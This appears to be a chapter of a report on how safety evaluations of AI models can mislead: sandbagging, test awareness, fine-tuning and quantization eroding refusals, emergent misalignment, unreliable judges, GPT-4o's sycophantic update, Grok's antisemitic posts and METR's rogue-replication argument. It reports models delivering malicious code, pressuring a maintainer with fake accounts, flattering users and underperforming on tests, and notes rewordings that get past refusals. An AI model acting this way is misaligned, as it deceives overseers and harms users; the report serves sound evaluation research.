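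A company deciding whether a model is dangerous may have little need to know why its score rose after training on a demonstration. The company can train every model this way and use the higher score. But the method requires a correct solution, which may be difficult to supply for tasks that no human expert can do. Models that researchers have trained to sandbag may also be easier to fix than models that learned to sandbag on their own.

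### Tests built from real usage

If models recognise tests because tests look artificial, testers could build tests from real work. They would take the record of a task a model has already done for a user, give a new model the first part, and see what it does next. OpenAI calls this method "deployment simulation" and has used it with internal coding traffic to forecast misaligned behaviour.

AISI's replays were a test of this type, because they started from a real transcript. Models questioned whether their tool results were fake less often in the replays than in the 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5's rate in the replays was 9%, but GPT-6 Astra was still so suspicious that the researchers left it out of their main replay results. A simulator still had to make up everything that happened after the starting point, and a capable model may notice that the material is simulated.

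Past usage also doesn't include situations that haven't come up yet. For example, nobody had a record of a model using fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer before Mythos 5 did it.

The best check on any of these methods is to compare a test's predictions with the model's later behaviour. The prediction for Mythos 5 was poor. Anthropic's system card rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but in AISI's 100 scenarios Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8. Some of that gap comes from runs that Opus 4.8 couldn't finish, and hacking challenges are only a small part of the card's audit.

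AISI's invented scenarios are better for comparing models than for predicting how often an attack will happen, because they all began after repeated failures, when the incentive to go outside the rules was strongest. The 60% figure comes from those scenarios, whereas in the original evaluation Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions of any kind in 21% of its runs.

Some behaviour appears only with longer use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic had added a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only during the monitored use that followed. The institute concludes that testing before release is still necessary, but that control should depend more on releasing models in stages and monitoring them.

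In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

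## How fine-tuning on harmless data changes safety scores

Even an honestly reported test result describes only one set of weights, and customers often change the weights by fine-tuning. In 2023 researchers found that fine-tuning can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests, even if the training examples are harmless. Later experiments mostly confirm the effect, but its size depends a lot on the model, the data and how researchers measure it.

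### How fine-tuning works

During fine-tuning, a program takes an example request and answer, calculates the probability of that answer under the model, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. The program does this for every example and often goes through the whole set several times, with each pass called an *epoch*.

Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so developers often use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. The paper that introduced it, *LoRA* (2021), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table of weights with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned model uses

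W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is a small number, the rank. Training changes only A and B. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, that means about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Neither method protects a model's refusals. Training makes the example answers more probable, but a harmless dataset usually contains no refusals of harmful requests.

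### The 2023 finding and its causes

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of ordinary requests and answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. Their harmful-response rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

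After one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised it somewhat less. Deliberately fine-tuning on harmful data had a far larger effect: ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful request.

Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful might work against its training to be harmless. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested the first idea on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. One of the eight, Llama-3.1-8B, originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began to list the steps, but after the same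 amount of training on school maths problems, it still refused.

The researchers built a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a request is harmful. They fitted it to each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 versions, even one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. It worked less well at the last point before the answer begins, where the activity for harmful requests had moved closer to the activity for harmless ones, most of all for the requests the model went on to answer.

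The model still contained the information that a request was harmful, which is good evidence against simple forgetting but doesn't prove that the drift caused the compliance. The probe was also less accurate on requests from sources it had not been fitted to. But Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They argue that fine-tuning disrupts the path from recognising harm to refusing, which would explain why a few safety examples can restore refusals. They observed the disruption after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples.

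The type of data also matters. In Cao and colleagues' LoRA experiments on the seven main models, fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 runs. Fine-tuning on maths problems or medical exam questions mostly made little difference, although the maths problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. A hospital's letters to patients are probably closer to Alpaca than to exam questions, so the hospital has reason to worry about fine-tuning on them. A law that covered only large modifications would miss training runs this small.

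### The same training with different random seeds

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how repeatable such results are. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 examples from Alpaca and the same number from Dolly, leaving out safety-related questions. They repeated each run five times, changing only the *random seed*, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the order of the examples.

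These runs and an extra experiment on Llama produced 150 checkpoints, one after each epoch of each run. The researchers tested them on 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. An automated judge counted an answer as harmful if it gave substantial content that directly helped with the request.

Fine-tuning substantially raised the harmful-response rate for both models on both datasets. In the extra experiment, the researchers replaced the datasets' answers with ones Llama had written itself, then trained Llama on those. This did much less damage, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions the model was safer than the original. Most of the damage therefore came from the new content in the datasets' original answers, not from LoRA or other mechanics of fine-tuning.

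Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but they link to download pages for the versions without that training, so there is some doubt about which versions they used. If they used the versions without it, the models would have refused few requests before fine-tuning, and part of the increase may come from learning to answer requests at all.

The researchers tested the models at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable word. At the higher temperature, 0.7, randomness in the answers adds to randomness in the training. In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

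### How much of the gap could be chance

To interpret this gap of 9 points, it helps to know how far apart five equally safe models would score. If a model complies with a share p of n independent requests, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a rate of 0.75 and 440 requests, the standard error is about 2.1 points. The highest and lowest of five normally distributed scores differ by 2.33 standard errors on average, so five models with the same true rate would typically span about 5 points. A gap of 9 points would occur in less than 2% of such groups. But Fraser and colleagues had about 40 groups of five (two models, two datasets, five epochs and two temperatures), so the largest gap could well reach 9 points by chance.

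All the runs got the same 440 requests, not separate random samples as this calculation assumes, so the chance spread should be smaller. Suppose each model always complies with 60% of the requests, always refuses 10%, and is equally likely to do either on the remaining 30%. The average compliance rate is still 75%, but the standard error falls to 1.3 points, and the scores of five equally compliant models would typically span about 3 points. A 9-point gap would then be very unlikely, even as the largest of 40 gaps.

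The seed therefore probably did affect the model's safety, though one extreme pair is a poor measure of how much. Cao and colleagues provide better evidence. They removed deliberate randomness from the answers by always taking the most probable word, and still found that results from three seeds for the same model and dataset differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, whether harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points depended on the seed.

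The effect isn't always that large. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.5 to 2.5 points across three seeds.

The usual standard error doesn't measure variation between training runs. It estimates sampling error, which is how much one model's score would change with new requests of the same kind, but training again produces a different model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling error on a 1,000-question benchmark that did not measure safety. A hospital that tests a fine-tuned model and then repeats the fine-tuning with a new seed should test the new model too.

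### Recovery in later epochs

In June 2026 the same Canadian laboratory complicated its earlier finding. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) objected that researchers studying fine-tuning often choose training settings arbitrarily, whereas a real developer would choose the settings that make the model best at its job. The team therefore used four datasets with checkable answers, covering school maths, science and reading comprehension, along with Alpaca.

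The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. They judged the responses mainly with Llama Guard 3, a Meta model trained to recognise unsafe content.

Safety generally got worse in the first two epochs and then improved. By the last epoch, both 8-billion-weight models had harmful-response rates similar to the originals'. Only the smallest model, Llama-1B, became more harmful on average. Accuracy was usually highest at the last epoch, so developers would probably choose a version from the end of training, after much of the recovery. The researchers don't know what causes the recovery.

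Fraser and colleagues had found that the rate stayed high or kept rising. The two studies used different training settings, including a tenfold difference in learning rate, but part of the disagreement may come from their use of different judges. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used the earlier study's judge, Llama-1B's compliance tended to rise over the epochs while harm as measured by Llama Guard fell.

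Both results can be right, because a model can comply with a request without saying anything harmful. In the 2025 study, a user asked for insults to use on a relative over politics, and a fine-tuned Llama model replied with a bland remark about the economy, which the judge counted as compliance.

The choice of test requests can also reverse a conclusion. After training on maths problems, Llama-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of requests chosen to be unambiguously harmful.

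### One-letter answers

Some of the apparent harm was a measurement error. One dataset consists of multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. Models trained on it began to answer unsafe requests with single letters too. Llama Guard marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter gives no useful help with a harmful request.

The same thing happened with true-or-false questions. In one test, a user claimed to have murdered a friend and asked how to destroy the evidence. The original Llama-8B first refused, then gave cleaning tips. The fine-tuned version answered "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked that as unsafe as well.

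Let q be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. The measured rate is then

s·q + f·(1 − q).

If 5% of a model's answers are harmful and the judge catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest, the measured rate of harmful answers is 6.4%. If fine-tuning then reduces every answer to a single letter and the judge flags 45% of them, the measured rate rises to 45% even though none of the answers is harmful.

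A similar judging error probably affected Qwen-4B's results. The version that did best on the science questions had a harmful-response rate of 48.7%, compared with 27.0% for the original. Using the same judge before and after training doesn't prevent the error, because training changed the kind of text the judge had to assess.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring *perplexity*, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability. A developer who saw high perplexity would know to read the answers before trusting the score. But one-letter answers aren't evidence of safety either, since they don't show whether the model would refuse. The researchers suggest rewriting unsafe requests to match the application's format, for instance as multiple-choice questions, and cite work showing that such questions can get past a model's refusals.

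### Changing the judge's instructions

Judges also disagree about coherent answers. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' answers to 400 unsafe requests under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending only on the instructions.

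That 24-point range is wider than the increase Qi and colleagues measured in Llama 2 after fine-tuning it on Alpaca. This doesn't undermine their result, since they used the same judge before and after, but a hospital can't compare its own rate with the one in a system card unless both come from the same judge with the same instructions.

The instructions mattered less for some models and subjects. GPT-4.1's rate changed by only 2.1 points, and DeepSeek V3 remained the least safe of the six almost regardless of wording. The rate for copyright requests changed by 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological requests. People can reasonably disagree about whether paraphrasing copyrighted text is harmful, so some of this variation reflects an unclear standard. Zhang had no human labels and could not say which instructions were most accurate.

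*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that judges agreed almost perfectly about how often models refuse harmless requests (a correlation of 0.990), but much less about harmful compliance in borderline answers (0.356).

### Changing the request or the temperature

A model with unchanged weights can also answer differently when the user rewords a request. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote 370 harmful requests in five forms and sent them all to five commercial models. The forms were the standard English wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect or hypothetical question.

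Average rates of unsafe answers changed little across the five forms, and no single form had the highest rate for every model. But 5% to 13% of requests got a safe answer in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one other form. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of requests in the standard wording and to 27.8% in at least one of the five forms. The higher figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep rewording a request.

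To rule out random variation between attempts, the researchers also sent the standard wording five times to two of the models at temperature zero. This produced no new unsafe answers, so the rewording made the difference. Rewording harmless requests also caused new refusals, at similar rates.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the decision to refuse changed between runs for 7.8% of prompts even at temperature zero, and for 19.4% at temperature 1. It recommends testing each prompt at least three times. Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 0.7 increased the average harmful-response rate for Llama but had no clear effect on Mistral.

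### Compressing the weights

Developers who run models on phones and laptops usually compress them first. *Quantization* compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the original space. Often a third party makes the copy, and nobody checks whether it refuses the same requests as the original.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their compressed copies and found changes in opposite directions. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get past a model's safety training), down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the drop doesn't simply reflect better recognition of harm.

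The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B was less safe than the original in a different test. Kaya supplied the first eight tokens (words or pieces of words) of a compliant answer and let the model continue. The automated judge rated 24.2% of the continuations harmful, compared with 18.0% for the original. Based on human labels, the increase was 19 points, with an interval of 6 to 33. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

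The 8-bit copies had about the same harmful-response rates as the originals, although the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of individual prompts. A few changed answers are therefore weak evidence that compression has affected a model's safety. A different 4-bit format didn't significantly change either the Llama or the Qwen2.5 model, so the number of bits doesn't predict the effect. Kaya concludes that each compressed copy needs its own comparison with the original.

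Stronger compression can affect other behaviour too. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that 3-bit compression made models give biased answers to 6% to 21% of the test items they had answered without bias before compression. Standard quality measures did not detect the change.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to innocent questions. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow task produces bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On a set of questions unrelated to programming, the original model gave no misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model gave them 20% of the time, including claims that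 AI should enslave humans.

The fine-tuned models typically still refused explicitly harmful requests. A company that tested only for refusals could therefore miss the problem completely.

Insecure code is not harmless data, and models trained on secure code didn't show the effect. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues think the model responds to the intent the examples seem to imply. But a developer may not know that its data is bad. Other researchers have produced the effect with wrong medical advice, which a hospital's old letters might contain. Most of these experiments used at least partly synthetic data, so it isn't clear how often a real company's records would cause the effect.

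Models with almost the same overall misalignment score can have very different problems. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, where they fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery and dangerous content. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no misalignment, which is further evidence that the bad answers caused it. The researchers trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between seeds.

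### What this implies for larger models

The fine-tuning studies by Fraser, Vishnubhotla, Cao and their colleagues mostly used open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so their percentages probably don't apply to the strongest models. Cao and colleagues gave three sizes of Qwen3 the same LoRA training. Among the versions whose refusals weakened, the 8-billion-parameter model complied with 23% to 34% of harmful requests and the 32-billion-parameter model with 13% to 22%. This suggests that fine-tuning may weaken refusals less in larger models, but results from one model family are weak evidence.

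Emergent misalignment seems to get worse as models become more capable. Betley and colleagues found almost none in weaker models, but about 50% misaligned answers in GPT-4.1. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a rise from 0% to 40.7% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model after training on risky financial data.

A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers can also add protections. Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o-mini on the same harmless datasets, and the resulting model was safer on average than the original. OpenAI's log showed that the company had tested the new model against its usage policies before allowing anyone to use it. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had also added safety measures, but could not see the process. The fine-tuned model still produced some threats and insults that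 the original had not.

None of these experiments fine-tuned a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, but they show that a customer can't assume a fine-tuned model will refuse as often as the underlying model. The results on wording and judges are easier to extend to models that capable, because those studies tested large commercial models, though mostly older ones.

### Fine-tuning methods that preserve safety

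Some methods try to prevent the damage during or after training. SafeLoRA compares the weights of a model before and after its safety training, and treats the difference as the direction of safe behaviour. After ordinary LoRA training, it checks each update against that direction. If an update doesn't match well enough, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that does. It needs both sets of weights, but no extra data or training.

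Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared it with ordinary LoRA. The table gives some of their results for the most accurate version of each model under each method.

| Model and task | Original harmful rate | LoRA: accuracy, harmful rate | SafeLoRA: accuracy, harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, maths | 5.1% | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% |
| Llama-1B, science with reasoning | 9.4% | 55.4%, 10.8% | 47.4%, 8.3% |
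| Qwen-4B, maths | 27.0% | 72.8%, 8.5% | 79.1%, 6.9% |
| Qwen-8B, science with reasoning | 6.8% | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% |
| Qwen-4B, multiple choice | 27.0% | 86.9%, 48.7% | 85.9%, 5.8% |

SafeLoRA more than halved Llama-8B's rate on maths with almost no loss of accuracy. On the science task with reasoning, it lowered Llama-1B's accuracy by 8 points and worsened both the rate and the accuracy of Qwen-8B. The largest apparent improvement, in the last row, is partly misleading because SafeLoRA also reduced the loss of coherence on this kind of task, so some of the improvement probably comes from giving the judge coherent answers to score.

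A simpler way to limit the damage is to mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 of them to Alpaca, the harmful-response rate of the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 did not lower the rate further.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* reports a stronger result for *replay*, which mixes earlier examples into later training. Three rounds of ordinary fine-tuning lowered Mistral-7B's refusal rate from 0.72 to 0.15, but with replay the rate ended at 0.99. A rate above the original model's could also mean that the model refuses too much, so a developer would need to test it on harmless requests too.

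Researchers have tried to prevent emergent misalignment by blocking part of the model's internal activity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a pattern of activity associated with misaligned answers and removed it throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size left it at 27.5%. Domingues and colleagues warn that some other interventions only hide the problem, producing models that pass standard tests but misbehave when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

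Because no method works reliably for every model and task, developers still have to test the fine-tuned model. Cao and colleagues' probe could reduce the work for a provider with thousands of fine-tuned versions to check. It reads the model's internal activity just before the answer, so it doesn't need a written answer or a judge. It ranked versions of the same model fairly well by how much their refusals had weakened. It can't measure how often a model gives harmful responses or compare different models, and customers can't use it without access to the model's internal activity.

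## Product updates and whether earlier test results still apply

Developers also change their own models after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness during the model's first year in ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 did well in OpenAI's pre-release tests, but it made the model flatter users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### OpenAI's flattering update

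OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses, an eagerness to please that researchers call *sycophancy*. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported that when someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

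OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday night, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it explained the training in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including ones to memory and to how recent the data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

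A small shift in the balance between signals can reverse what training favours. Suppose the program scores each answer as

(1 − w) × main signal + w × user approval.

In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has a weight of 0.2 and the main signal has the remaining 0.8, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the two are weighted equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The ranking changes when the weight on user feedback passes 1/3. OpenAI has not published its real weights or an experiment that separates the effects of the different changes.

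### Why OpenAI's tests did not stop it

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran an *A/B test*, in which different groups of users get different versions and the company compares the results. OpenAI chose a version known internally as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users had preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

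The A/B test was a poor check on the new training signal because both depended on users' approval. If people like flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the more flattering model then does better in the A/B test. Arena's votes have the same weakness.

The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which don't involve real users, were also good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. According to OpenAI, the tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. It had tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them mainly to track progress. OpenAI's principles for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, so OpenAI could have tested for it before the update.

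Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. The company released the update anyway because of good results from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

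OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to let some users opt into early testing and to announce even subtle updates.

Restoring the previous version, from late March, did not fully solve the problem because that version was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. In a test that only compared each new version with the last one, March's level of flattery would have counted as normal.

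### Grok's extra instructions

A product's behaviour can also change while the model's weights stay the same. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that on 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X, sometimes unprompted. xAI attributed this to a code change that was "independent of the underlying language model".

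xAI's statement, which the page *Groks instructies* reproduces, dates the change to about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July. The new code accidentally added an old set of instructions to the ones Grok normally received. xAI switched off the bot at about 3:13 PM the next day, which fits its figure of 16 hours.

To find the cause, xAI ran *ablations*, removing parts of the system to see what changed. It identified three harmful instructions, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Reflecting the tone of a thread that already contained hate speech meant producing more hate speech.

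xAI said it normally tests a new underlying model first by itself, then again after connecting it to the Grok bot with its system prompt and tools. The second test includes simulated X users with different personalities. This is the right kind of test for an application, but xAI did not explain whether the July code change had gone through it. If engineers can change a bot's instructions without triggering the test, the earlier results no longer apply to the bot that people are using.

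The evidence supports xAI's claim that the instructions triggered the outburst, but it doesn't rule out that the underlying model contributed. xAI noted that its other services using Grok models were unaffected, as one would expect if the instructions were the cause. But those services also had no threads of hostile X posts for the models to imitate.

Besides the accidental change, xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the new instructions also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

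Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces a later post in which Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". His post suggests that the instructions were not the only cause. Instructions can only bring out behaviour that the weights allow, and another model might have refused to imitate the posts. To separate the effects of the instructions from those of the weights, someone would have to give the same instructions and threads to several models.

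Editing a prompt can also hide a fault in a model. The same month, critics found that Grok 4 often consulted Musk's opinions on sensitive subjects. xAI added a system prompt instruction against this and said that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works" (The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025)). A tester who checked only the patched product might miss the fault, which could reappear in another application with a different prompt.

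### METR's argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

Evaluators sometimes have to decide whether an old conclusion still covers a new version. In November 2025 METR made an explicit argument about this for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered two dangers: that a model might speed up AI research more than tenfold, and that it might acquire and defend the resources to survive without human help, which METR calls *rogue replication*.

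The argument had four steps:

1. METR had already found that incremental improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create either danger.
2. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was an incremental improvement. It had no risk-critical changes in its architecture, its training incentives or what it could access, and its 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5.
3. If the trend continued, OpenAI's models would stay below a 20-hour horizon for the next six months.
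4. Models below that level would be unlikely to create either danger.

The first step is partly circular. METR defined "incremental" as an improvement no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no meaningful risk-relevant change in architecture or access. An evaluator therefore has to measure the new model before knowing whether the old finding covers it. METR acknowledged the problem and said that in future it would define the covered period by inputs, such as elapsed time or growth in computing power.

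In the second step, the measurement is better evidence than its wide interval suggests, because the comparison between the new model and GPT-5 is more reliable than either estimate by itself. The new model's interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes, which includes GPT-5's estimate, but the uncertainty comes largely from the choice of tasks and affects both models in similar ways. When METR removed seven faulty tasks, both models' time horizons rose by about 28%.

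METR also checked whether other choices would change its conclusion. Removing the faulty tasks and counting cheating as success raised the estimate to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. METR considered this "far from concerning". The check was deliberately unfavourable, because METR had looked for faulty tasks only among failures. Still, if the true value were near the upper limit, there would be little room for six months of progress before reaching 20 hours.

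METR had much less direct evidence that nothing important had changed in training. In response to a checklist from METR, OpenAI said it had not suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any known technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance. METR assumed these answers were true without verifying them. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) states that OpenAI's answers to an earlier checklist increased METR's confidence in its GPT-5 results.

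A company can also be honestly mistaken about its model. OpenAI told METR on 11 November that a particular checkpoint was final. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR collected its main results after the warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. An evaluator that relied on the earlier results could have been describing the wrong version before the model was released.

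For the third step, METR estimated how quickly the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing. It allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had already been using equally capable models internally for 60 days, and took a high estimate from the range of projections. This gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the current one. METR raised its limit to 20 hours to allow for other methods, but assumed no exceptional breakthrough or large jump in computing power.

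Later results don't settle whether the forecast was right. Soon after the six months ended, METR made three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol using a newer set of tasks, and they fell on both sides of the 20-hour limit.

The last step relies on METR's judgement about how benchmark scores relate to real work. METR argued that speeding up research tenfold would require almost complete automation, because people would otherwise have to review the model's code. If review takes a share v of the time the work used to take, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/v, even if the model writes the code instantly. The limit is 10 times when v is 10% and 5 times when v is 20%. METR thought careful review often takes more than 10%. The argument is good as long as people review the code, but a company in a hurry could review less or have another model do it.

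The conclusion also covered less than the old one. METR did not assess alignment, misuse or persuasion. In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR had considered whether the model might sabotage its developer, but this time it left out most of that question because a convincing answer might need much deeper cooperation with OpenAI.

METR was reasonable to reuse the GPT-5 finding for the two dangers it considered, mainly because it ran the time-horizon test again. Reusing the finding saved some work on linking scores to dangers, but METR still needed two weeks, new measurements and OpenAI's cooperation.

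### Full retests, short tests and staged releases

Repeating every test after every change would be safest but is often impractical. A large company could manage a two-week evaluation for each of five major updates, or ten weeks in total, but not for every prompt edit. Companies therefore use a *regression suite*, a shorter set of tests that checks whether a change has made anything worse.

In the spring of 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three small changes in the product. The underlying models had not changed, and people who used them directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

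| Change | Were the weights changed? | Time before reversal or shutdown | What happened in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes | 4 to 5 days | Offline tests looked good and users liked it |
| Grok's old instructions | No | 16 hours | xAI did not specify |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | No | 34 days | Slightly lower ability, much less delay |
| Claude Code: bug that deleted earlier reasoning | No | 15 days | It passed code reviews and automated tests |
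| Claude Code: limits on answer length | No | 4 days | Weeks of tests found no decline |

Testing had correctly indicated that less reasoning would slightly reduce ability, and Anthropic accepted that reduction until users objected. The bug was harder to find because it affected only sessions idle for more than an hour, and another internal change hid it in most sessions when staff tried the product. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers get.

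A line in the system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and generally to 100 words in a final answer. When Anthropic later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A short test can easily miss a small drop in performance. Suppose a model solves 70% of coding tasks and a new prompt lowers this to 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 3,800 separate tasks for each version. If both versions attempt the same tasks and get different results on 10% of them, about 870 tasks are enough. Even with shared tasks, a suite of 100 would usually miss the drop.

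More tasks would have helped with GPT-4o only if some of them measured flattery. Testers also need to run the suite on the finished combination of changes, not just on each change separately. OpenAI's changes had looked good individually, and Anthropic found that the length limits caused damage in combination with other prompt changes.

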